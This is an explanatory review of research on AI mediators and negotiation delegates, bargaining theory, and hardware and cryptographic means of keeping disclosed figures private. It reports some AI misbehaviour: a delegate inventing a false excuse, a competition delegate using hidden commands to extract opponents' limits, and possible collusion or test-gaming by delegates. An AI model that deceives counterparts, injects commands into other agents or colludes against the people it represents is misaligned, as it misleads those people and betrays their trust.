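Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, simulated more than 14,000 mediations to study which disputes settle. LLMs played both mediators and disputants in scenarios based on 330 civil cases published by China's Supreme People's Court. By default, 82 per cent of mediations succeeded. The rate was 99 per cent when the researchers told every party to collaborate, 29 per cent when they told one party to compete, and 11 per cent when they told every party to compete. Parties told to put others first agreed 97 per cent of the time but scored only 53 out of 100 for satisfaction, compared with 61 for the collaborators.

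To check whether the simulations were realistic, legal experts reconstructed how 20 of the disputes were mediated, and experts then compared the reconstructions with the simulations. They had no preference between the two on most of the 18 aspects compared. But the real transcripts are confidential, so the comparison shows only that the simulations resemble what lawyers think a mediation looks like.

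In these simulations, the researchers choose how stubborn the parties are, and that choice largely determines how often the parties settle. The gap between settlement rates of 11 and 99 per cent therefore reflects how an LLM acts when told to be competitive. We can't infer from it how many real disputants are that competitive, or whether a mediator could make them less so. A simulated employer also has no money to lose and no grudge from past dealings, and nobody can check six months later whether he paid.

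### Tests in real disputes

There is very little evidence from actual cases. Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case* describes a British trainer who claimed about £2,000 in unpaid fees from a client. After three months of dispute, they settled in under an hour using Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian tool that uses algorithms in place of a human mediator. The result is encouraging, but one success can't show how often the tool fails.

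Adri, an AI mediator from the company Dyspute.ai, is a more recent attempt. LawSites' *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2* (2026) reports that the company considers Adri best suited to two-party disputes over less than $25,000, which people often don't pursue. A human mediator can watch the case on a dashboard and step in if it stalls. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that pilots with mediation providers are only beginning to produce data, and that the company doesn't expect courts to volunteer to test Adri. No completed trial seems to have compared an AI mediator with experienced professionals in real disputes.

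### When AI advises only one side

Many people in disputes already consult AI, but usually on their own. Hindustan Times' *People Are Using AI for Divorce Advice* describes a survey of 133 lawyers at one US family-law firm, in which 80 per cent said clients had sent them material they believed was AI-generated. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that AI makes cases harder to settle, because clients arrive with unrealistic expectations and irrelevant case law, and second-guess their lawyers' advice.

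Modest overconfidence can prevent a settlement. In Fearon's $100 dispute, fighting costs each side $20. If each side's chatbot persuades it that it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55 from a trial, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. The same is true whenever both sides put their chances above 70 per cent. HCR Law's *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* (2026) warns that when both parties rely on AI, their positions can move further apart.

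One man in the Hindustan Times story asked a chatbot whether a judge would reduce the support he paid his former wife. It predicted an easy win without asking for his financial statements. He hired a lawyer, persuaded the lawyer to follow the chatbot's strategy, and lost. A second firm brought in a forensic accountant, and a judge has since tentatively suspended the payments. The chatbot may have been right that he had a case, but he spent nearly two years and a first lawyer's fees following its advice.

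Lawyers have reasons to be critical of chatbots, since they compete with them for work and tend to see the cases that go wrong. Among first-hand accounts of AI legal help on Reddit, *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) found about 20 favourable ones for every adverse one, though nobody verified the outcomes. However, *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that in US federal civil cases, courts dismissed complaints by people without lawyers more often if the text showed signs of AI writing. Overconfidence is one possible reason, but neither study measured whether people settled less.

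*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who consulted a flattering AI about a personal conflict were less willing to repair it than people who consulted a less flattering one. Their stated willingness was 28 per cent lower with hypothetical chats and 10 per cent lower with live ones. The flattering AI was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An AI mediator that hears from both sides at least has both points of view to work with.

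One-sided advice may also reopen a settled dispute. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a disability claim that Nippon had settled. *Chatbots, Counsel, And Caution* (Duprey, 2026) explains that the claimant came to believe the settlement was flawed, and when her lawyers declined to challenge it, she dismissed them and turned to ChatGPT. Nippon alleges that the chatbot then encouraged her to attack the agreement in court, and says it spent $300,000 defending the settlement, which it had already paid. No court had ruled on Nippon's allegations when National Law Review's *Are AI Tools Practicing Law?* (2026) described the case in April.

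## What happens when AI agents negotiate for people?

Unlike chatbots that advise people in disputes, an AI delegate does the bargaining itself and may accept an offer without first asking its principal, the party it represents. In 2022, Meta's Cicero negotiated alliances in plain English in an online league for the board game Diplomacy, and finished in the top tenth of players who played more than one game. Delegates now handle real contracts too. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart uses an automated platform to negotiate with more suppliers than its staff could deal with individually.

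### Bargains too small for a person's time

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could reduce transaction costs by doing much of the work of finding, negotiating and drafting deals very cheaply. They expect people to use AI agents first where they already pay someone to act for them, such as an estate agent or a recruiter. More importantly, people could make deals that nobody bothers to negotiate today.

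Suppose one of the fifty households on the river would pay up to $50 to have another's pump silent on Saturday mornings, and the other would agree for anything over $10. A deal would produce joint gains of $40. But if each household needs an hour to negotiate and values that hour at $30, the talks would cost $60, so neither starts them. Two AI delegates that negotiated the deal for $1 each would leave $38 of the gains. That is a small sum for one pair, but fifty households form 1,225 pairs.

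*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies whose suppliers are too small to be worth a negotiator's time. It warns that an AI agent's systematic errors would affect those contracts just as widely as its savings. Making negotiation cheaper also doesn't stop either side from misstating its price or breaking its promise.

### From instructions to a closed deal

A delegate first has to learn what its principal wants. This is fairly easy when the principal is the farmer with the irrigation pump, who wants a high price and a quick sale. But a house buyer may care about the price, the commute, the schools, the age of the building and much else. Shahidi and colleagues expect the number of such factors to be a good predictor of where people adopt delegates. They also point out that the principal can't put every preference into words, and that the delegate may misread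 what the principal does say.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings for them, one agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly from an interview of less than ten minutes, but evidently had no information about what he owned.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs haggle over cars, electronics and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price and not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Many buyers revealed it anyway when the seller asked. Some sellers then quoted a price close to that budget, even above the retail price, and the buyers accepted.

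Delegates buying with large budgets also stopped haggling sooner. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points with the size of the budget. The delegates seem to have treated any price they could afford as good enough. If the farmer's neighbour tells such a delegate he can spend up to $9,000, it may pay $8,500 for a pump the farmer would have sold for $6,500.

The delegate can check with its principal before accepting an offer. A farmer saves little time if she has to approve every offer, but she can't catch a mistake if she approves none. One compromise is to have the delegate accept anything above $8,000, refuse anything below $6,000 and ask her about the rest. Shahidi and colleagues regard knowing when to defer as a central problem in designing delegates.

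People don't always improve the deals they review. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with an AI that recommended moves, commented on the player's own ideas or acted for the player. They preferred the version that made recommendations, but they did best with the one that acted for them. When players made the final decision, they changed or ignored good proposals. But the rules of a game fix what each outcome is worth, while in real life people know things about their own wishes that their agents don't. The owner of the snowboard, for example, would have rejected the purchase immediately. Review probably helps most with catching deals that the person doesn't want, and least with judging whether an offer is good.

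The final step is to close the deal or walk away. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to refuse any price outside their limits, and sometimes set the buyer's budget below the seller's cost, so that the only correct outcome was no deal. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 2.2 per cent. No model overspent when the budget covered the retail price, so the models' weakness was in walking away. Other negotiations ran to the limit of 30 rounds because the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one.

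These models are old, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. A payment system could also enforce a spending limit by blocking any payment above it, even if the delegate doesn't follow instructions. Whether a delegate's acceptance legally binds the person it represents is a separate problem.

### A market without human approval

Most experiments with delegates use invented goods and simulated principals, but Project Deal used real goods and real people. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025 its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegates should behave. Each employee's answers went into their delegate's instructions. For a week the delegates advertised items, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack chat without consulting anyone. Anthropic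 doesn't recommend deploying agents this way in the real world.

The delegates made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. One employee let Claude buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Another offered a colleague a free day with her dog. While two delegates were arranging this, one invented an excuse for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving house. The outing went ahead, but inventing details about something like the condition of a car could cause real trouble.

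Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side, and the ratings averaged about 4. Forty-six per cent said they would pay for such a service. However, the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the delegates, and they were trading with colleagues. Strangers might bargain harder and be less forgiving if a delegate mistakenly bought them a second snowboard.

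### What a weaker delegate costs

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market alongside the real one. In the real market and one of the copies, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's delegate had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, comparing the two groups gives good evidence of how the model itself affected the results.

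| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | .057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | .030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | .378 |

These differences are sizable next to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. In the real market, each employee averaged about five deals. At that rate, having the weaker model would cost someone roughly $14, plus whatever they lost by making fewer deals.

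The price estimates compare the same items across markets, but they cover only completed sales, which weren't a random sample. If Opus was better at picking promising partners, the estimates overstate its skill at haggling.

The people with weaker delegates don't seem to have noticed. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared both sets of results without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, this split is consistent with guessing (*p* = .345) but also with a real preference for Opus. Either way, the difference can't have been obvious. It would be even harder to notice in an ordinary market, where nobody sees the deal a better delegate would have made.

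Zhu and colleagues also found that weaker models got worse deals. They used deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest negotiators, as a baseline, then replaced one copy with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive houses probably largely determine these percentages.

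In that experiment, the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. The discount varied by 14.9 percentage points between the best and worst sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by 2.6 points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The imbalance may come from the experiment's design, in which only the seller knew the wholesale cost, since in Project Deal a stronger model was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers. If the imbalance did hold generally, shoppers would gain little by paying for a better model. Zhu and colleagues worry most about shoppers who rely on a small model on their phone while large merchants use the best models available.

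Giving everyone the same AI model would not make their delegates equal, because a delegate's performance also depends on its instructions. In February 2025, MIT researchers held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every delegate ran on the same model and negotiated with every other delegate twice in each scenario. Vaccaro and colleagues found large differences between delegates across the 180,098 negotiations. One of the delegates that captured the most value used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their limits, and its designer worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation.

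In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions seemed to matter little. Delegates told to bargain aggressively were not significantly more likely to sell an item and didn't pay less for what they bought. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. A likely reason for the contrast is that the competitors put in more effort. They had several days, a place to test their delegates and prizes to win, whereas the employees made a few remarks in a short interview. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which outcomes varied substantially between the people the agents represented.

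### Larger gains or a larger share

The extra $2.68 that an Opus seller received came from the buyer, so it did not increase their joint gains. A delegate can increase those gains by completing a worthwhile deal that would otherwise have failed, by finding a trade like the one in the jersey dispute, or by finding a partner who suits its principal better.

The MIT competition tested the first two. Delegates haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated rental and employment contracts that covered several issues. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each delegate's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness in pursuing its own interests).

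Warm delegates reached more deals than other delegates. When failed negotiations are included, they also earned more for their principals and created more joint value. Among completed deals, they earned fewer points in the contract negotiations and created no more joint value than the others. Warmth seems to have helped by preventing breakdowns rather than by improving terms. Suppose a warm delegate closes 90 of 100 negotiations at 45 points each and a cold one closes 75 at 50 points each. The warm delegate earns less per deal but finishes with 4,050 points, compared with 3,750 for the cold one.

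Dominant delegates took a larger share when they reached a deal, but their talks broke down more often. In price haggling, they still claimed more on average, even counting the failed talks. Someone selling a single item may therefore prefer a dominant delegate. If both sides choose one, more sales that would have benefited both may fail.

According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), an AI agent can be both warm and dominant, which people rarely manage for long. The competition did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that he expects warmth to matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

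The results of the competition's best all-round delegate suggest that creating value and claiming it are compatible. Its instructions told it to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues reported that it reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. Some of its success was probably luck, since it was the best of hundreds of entries, but negotiation teachers also recommend careful preparation to people.

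It is harder to tell from Project Deal whether stronger delegates increase the total number of deals. In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku, but some of these may have replaced deals that someone with Haiku would have made for the same item. If stronger delegates increase the total, all-Opus markets should have more sales. The real market, which was all Opus, had 186 completed sales, while the other three markets averaged about 199. One of those three was also all Opus, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that stronger delegates led to more deals.

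There is better evidence that delegates can find suitable partners. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which customers' delegates dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. They scored each purchase by a simple formula:

Utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is the order's value to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the order's average price, and *P* is the price paid. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. If a meal costs $10 on average, *V* is $20, so a customer who pays $9 for the right meal gains $11. A customer who pays $8 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $8, so finding the right restaurant matters far more than saving a dollar.

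The delegates had to ask each business about its prices and amenities. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses to choose from. Results were worse when delegates had to search for businesses themselves, but the best models still beat a rule of buying the cheapest matching menu without asking about amenities.

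Prices and points don't capture everything people want from a negotiation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that LLMs and people could get similar results while bargaining quite differently, and that people apparently followed unwritten rules of fairness. One employee in Project Deal wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". A delegate that got another $3 out of a colleague would have served him badly, although it would have scored better in most of these experiments.

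### When everyone has a delegate

Shahidi and colleagues, who make the Coasean case, also raise the main objection to it. They warn that using a delegate may be rational for each person, but the market as a whole may work badly once everyone does it. One reason they give is congestion. Suppose 100 people are looking for work, there are ten jobs, and each person applies for two because an application takes an evening. Each employer reads about 20 applications. If delegates make applying effortless, everyone applies for all ten jobs and each employer gets 100 applications. Ten people still get hired, but anyone who applied for only two jobs would be at a disadvantage. They also expect price obfuscation. For example, sellers might split a price into fees that a delegate can't easily compare.

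In the simulated market, Bansal and colleagues found that delegates chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Restaurants in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by cooking better. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

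Better models, or a rule that makes a delegate wait for several offers, might keep delegates from accepting offers too quickly. Congestion could get worse as delegates improve, because a more capable delegate can send more applications. A fee for each application would discourage this but would also bring back some of the transaction costs that delegates are supposed to remove. Delegates might also learn to collude with each other against their principals' interests.

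Competition between providers may not correct these problems either. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that users can't see whether a delegate got the best offer or favoured a sponsored product. If people can't tell a good delegate from a poor one, as Project Deal suggests, providers have less reason to offer a good one and can more easily take commissions from sellers. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for independent tests of delegates, but providers could train their delegates to do well on the tests without making them better at getting what their principals want.

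## Will people tell an AI intermediary what they hide from each other?

An AI mediator can suggest good terms only if the parties tell it what they want, and they may hold back for two reasons. The farmer selling her irrigation pump may worry that she will get a lower price if she admits that the dealer offered only $6,000. An inventor looking for funding may worry that someone will copy the idea. Secrecy would protect the inventor but do little for the farmer, because the mediator would still use her figure to suggest a price.

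### Why honesty is expensive in a bargain

Suppose the mediator asks each side privately for its limit and proposes the price halfway between. If both are honest, the farmer reports $6,000, the neighbour reports $9,000, and the price is $7,500. If the farmer reports $8,000 instead, the price rises to $8,500. She risks losing the sale, since the neighbour's limit might be below $8,000, but some exaggeration is usually worth the risk. The neighbour has the same reason to understate his limit. Sometimes the two misstatements together prevent a deal both would have wanted.

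Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no set of rules can completely prevent this. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but sees the other's value as a random draw from a known range. The two draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Both sides care only about their average gain. Either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and nobody outside adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads rational parties to trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

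Some rules do make both sides honest, but they need outside money. Under one such rule, the sale goes ahead whenever the neighbour's reported limit is higher than the farmer's. The neighbour pays the farmer's reported limit, and the farmer receives the neighbour's. Neither side's report affects its own price, only whether they trade, so both do best by telling the truth. But the neighbour pays $6,000 and the farmer receives $9,000, so someone else has to supply the other $3,000. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that to get an honest report from either side, the rules must offer that side the entire gains from trade. The rules can't do this for both sides without outside money.

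In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* (the least she would accept) are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Chance of a trade | Average gain per trade | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever *v* exceeds *c* | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Trade when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 1/2 | 9/64 |
| Trade at a fixed price of 1/2 if both accept | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

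Achieving the full gains of 1/6 would require an outsider to add a subsidy averaging another 1/6. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure trades only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 and captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. The 44 per cent of worthwhile trades it misses are the ones with the least to gain. The fixed price captures 75 per cent of the possible gains and gives nobody a reason to lie.

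Two traders can reach 84 per cent without a clever mediator by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the seller names 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer names 2*v*/3 + 1/12, where *c* is the least the seller would accept and *v* is the most the buyer would pay, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the object is a water tank and the scale runs from $0 to $1,000, a seller who would accept $400 asks for about $517 and a buyer who would pay $600 offers about $483, so they miss a deal worth $200.

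### Why a cleverer mediator faces the same limit

Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers even a perfect mediator. For any bargaining procedure, with any number of rounds, they imagine a broker who hears each side's value in confidence, works out how each would have bargained, and gives them the result that bargaining would have produced. If a party could gain by lying to this broker, it could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original procedure, so it wasn't bargaining rationally. They therefore only need to consider brokers with whom each side does best by being honest, and they show that none of these can complete every worthwhile trade. An AI mediator that reasons perfectly and never leaks what it hears is at best one of these brokers.

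Real bargaining may fall well short of the limit, which leaves room for AI to help. Schottmüller (2023) notes in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* that the game in which both sides name a price has other equilibria, with gains from zero to the 84 per cent. A mediator might guide people to a better one, or keep them from walking out in anger.

The theorem also doesn't cover every sale. In the story of the pump, a price of $8,500 suits both sides whichever offer the dealer made, but the neighbour would rather gamble on a low offer.

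### Conditions that would make honesty easier

Allowing evidence is probably the most useful change. The theorem assumes that the mediator has to take each side's word, but the farmer could show the mediator the dealer's written offer. If the dealer offered $8,000, she will gladly prove it, so the neighbour can infer from her silence that the offer was lower. Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) explains that the possibility of proof is often enough to make people act as if everyone had disclosed everything. Unravelling can fail when proof is expensive, or when the neighbour can't tell whether the farmer is hiding an offer or never got one in writing.

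An AI mediator could check documents with little effort, but no document shows how badly the neighbour wants a pump. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that a party with evidence can also end up worse off, in some equilibria, than if it had none. For example, once the neighbour expects to see the dealer's letter, a farmer with a $6,000 offer can no longer keep him unsure about the offer.

A public body could also pay the subsidy. In the standard example, it would pay each pair 1/6 on average to raise their gains from 9/64 to 1/6, an increase of about 0.026. The traders keep the money, so it isn't wasted, but taxpayers would pay more than six times what the extra trades are worth.

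Repeated dealings may help, since a mediator that handled many sales for the same farmer would notice if she claimed a high limit every time. This is a weak check on any single sale, because nobody finds out what she would have accepted.

The theorem also assumes that both sides work out the most profitable lie. Many people can't or won't, and their honesty makes deals easier to reach. AI delegates could reduce this honesty because they can easily calculate how much to exaggerate. But the delegates that revealed their budgets to car and house sellers were more honest than the people they represented would have wanted.

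Competition also reduces the problem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of research showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. That helps someone selling a common model of pump, but not two states that share a border or a couple getting divorced.

Schottmüller proposes giving both sides less information about their own interests. Suppose the buyer learns only whether *v* is above 1/3, and the seller only whether *c* is below 2/3. If both answers are yes, they trade at a price of 1/2. This yields gains of 4/27, about 89 per cent of what is possible, because people who know less have less to lie about. Slightly finer information raises the figure to 97.5 per cent. Schottmüller also describes a procedure by Gottardi and Mezzetti that captures all the gains, in which a mediator goes back and forth between the sides, telling each a little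 more every time. An AI system that valued goods for both sides could in principle do this, but only if the parties didn't find out more on their own.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

Sometimes a party could prove its case but fears what the other side would do with the proof, as Japan did before its 1904 war with Russia. Di Giovanni and Clifton analyse a similar example in which country 1 proposes a division of some territory without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and country 2 rejects it and fights if its army is strong. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also discover where its defences are weak.

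Suppose country 2's weak point is in one of two places. Country 1 gains a payoff of 0.2 from a surprise attack on the right place and loses 0.5 from an attack on the wrong one. If it had to guess, it would lose 0.15 on average, so it doesn't attack. Once inspectors have reported the location, it can attack and gain 0.2. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that proof could have prevented.

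Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is for each country to hand its decisions to a device that can respond to the other country's device. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. If country 1 submits any other device, country 2's reveals nothing and carries out a punishment fixed in advance. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, rational parties can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others punished it, including every such outcome that is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without making someone else worse off.

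The result doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because Di Giovanni and Clifton assume that a party can withhold facts but can't fake them. It also shows only that good outcomes are possible. Many bad outcomes are equilibria too, and the parties still have to settle on an equilibrium. Above all, the devices have to bind their owners, and Di Giovanni and Clifton state that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the necessary transparency and power to commit.

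They do suggest that AI agents might come closer if each put a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

### Secrets inside a processor

The closest thing to such a box today is a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to run a program so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. Intel and AMD build these environments into processors for data centres. The processor isolates the protected program from all other software on the machine, including the operating system.

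The parties also need evidence that the right program is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a processor can supply it, through a procedure called remote attestation. For the two farms on the aquifer, it could work like this:

1. The farms agree on the mediator's program and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
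2. A hosting company loads the program, and the processor computes the fingerprint of what it has actually loaded.
3. Each farm sends the processor a new random number.
4. The processor returns a report containing the fingerprint and the random number, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
5. Each farm checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with its own, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out an old report.

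If everything matches, the farms send their figures over an encrypted connection to the protected program. They no longer have to trust the hosting company's software or the staff who run it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, they still have to trust AMD and whoever has physical possession of the machine.

The primer also points out that the hardware protects the environment a program runs in, not the program itself. If the mediator's program prints the farmer's limit at the end of the session, secure hardware won't stop it. Such a leak is harder to rule out with an LLM, because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its billions of numerical settings. A matching fingerprint shows that both sides are dealing with the model they agreed on, but it doesn't show that the model will keep secrets or stay neutral.

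### Computing without a trusted machine

Secure multiparty computation is an alternative that needs no special hardware. The parties compute a result together by exchanging scrambled pieces of their data, without seeing each other's data. Suppose three farms want to know how much they pumped in total. Each splits its own figure into three random-looking shares that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others.

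| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A's figure | 12 | 61 | −23 | 50 |
| Farm B's figure | 35 | −20 | 65 | 80 |
| Farm C's figure | −7 | 19 | 18 | 30 |
| Published subtotal | 40 | 60 | 60 | 160 |

Each farm adds up the shares it holds and publishes only that subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 160, the true total, and no farm has seen another's figure. But if B and C share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from the total to find A's. Keeping the figures secret during the computation doesn't prevent people from working them out from the result. It also doesn't prevent a farm from entering a false figure, which would make the total false.

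This method works best when the parties can state exactly what they want to compute, such as the sum of three numbers. No one can write a formula for judging from two long letters whether a fair settlement exists. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes that an AI model could do such work as a trusted third party. The parties would agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and what it may answer. If two people wanted to know which of them is richer, for example, the model would receive two numbers and could reply only "first" or "second".

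Shumailov and colleagues require that the model remember nothing between uses, that the parties be able to control and verify where information goes, and that the model be trustworthy and good enough at the task. They say current technology only partly meets these requirements, and they concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proof. People have to test a model's discretion and accuracy, and a test can miss a case that matters. Running the model inside a trusted execution environment would help control information, but full attestation would generally require a model whose settings are public.

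Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if someone can ask repeatedly. Suppose the neighbour can enter a figure and learn whether it is above the farmer's limit, which he knows is between $6,000 and $9,000. He can halve the remaining range each time and find her limit to within a dollar in 12 attempts. To prevent this, the system would have to allow each side only one attempt or make every figure a binding offer.

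### An invention that the investor's agent forgets

Inventors face a dilemma that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, and doesn't need to pay afterward. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) lets the inventor sue if the investor uses the idea anyway, but she has to discover and prove the misuse. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes that AI delegates negotiate inside a trusted execution environment instead.

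The investor gives his delegate a maximum budget, and the inventor gives hers the invention. Inside the environment, the inventor's delegate reveals the invention, the investor's delegate assesses it, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the program deletes the whole session, whereas a human negotiator could not promise to forget what they had heard.

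Suppose an invention would be worth $1 million with the investor's backing and $400,000 to the inventor alone. She reveals nothing without protection, so the investor gains nothing. If she is protected, the delegates split the extra $600,000 equally, so the investor pays her $700,000 and gains $300,000. In general, if the invention is worth *ω* with backing and she could earn a fraction *α* of that alone, the price is *ω*(1 + *α*)/2. Her payment rises with the value of what she shows, so she does best by showing everything.

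This works because the model contains only one secret, which the investor's delegate can inspect. Real negotiators may have other secrets. The investor may hide how much the invention would add to his existing business, and the inventor may hide how little she could earn alone. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit could then apply again. The hardware also doesn't protect the delegates from each other. Hidden commands like those in MIT's negotiation competition could still make a delegate reveal its negotiating limits, which couldn't leak to the outside world but could change the price.

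Inventors can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove single facts about an invention without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer doesn't know which facts to ask about. For example, a buyer who learns that something can lift 10,000 pounds may assume it is a forklift when it is an elephant. A single fact can also be valuable in itself, because a rival who learns that something is possible knows where to direct its own research.

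Stephenson and colleagues also consider the risk that the companies providing the hardware steal the invention. Their remedy is to divide the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude. Each theft has a probability *p* of detection, and a provider caught stealing pays a penalty *C*. The most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect is then:

Maximum value = *k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

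Here (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that all *k* thefts go unnoticed. With three providers, a penalty of $1 million and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the limit is $21 million. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the limit falls to about $1.1 million. An inventor whose idea is worth more than the limit should disclose only part of it.

The delegates may also make mistakes. In the model, the investor's budget prevents extreme overpayment and the inventor's delegate can refuse a low offer, so both sides still benefit on average unless the errors are large. But errors in the model are random and no worse for complicated inventions. A real AI delegate may well make larger errors about an unfamiliar chemical process than about a simple gadget, and it can't test either in a laboratory.

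### When the agents don't trust the box

An NDAI agreement works only if the inventor's delegate is willing to talk about the invention. An LLM can't detect what kind of machine it is running on, so it has to rely on the text it receives. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten LLMs respond to different evidence of security. Each played an inventor's delegate and answered an investor's delegate who asked about the invention. Another LLM scored how much the answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The experiment used ten inventions and 2,000 runs.

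| Information given to the delegate | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.303 |
| The environment is secure, with no proof | 0.445 |
| The environment is secure, and attestation succeeded | 0.468 |
| The environment is secure, but attestation failed | 0.091 |

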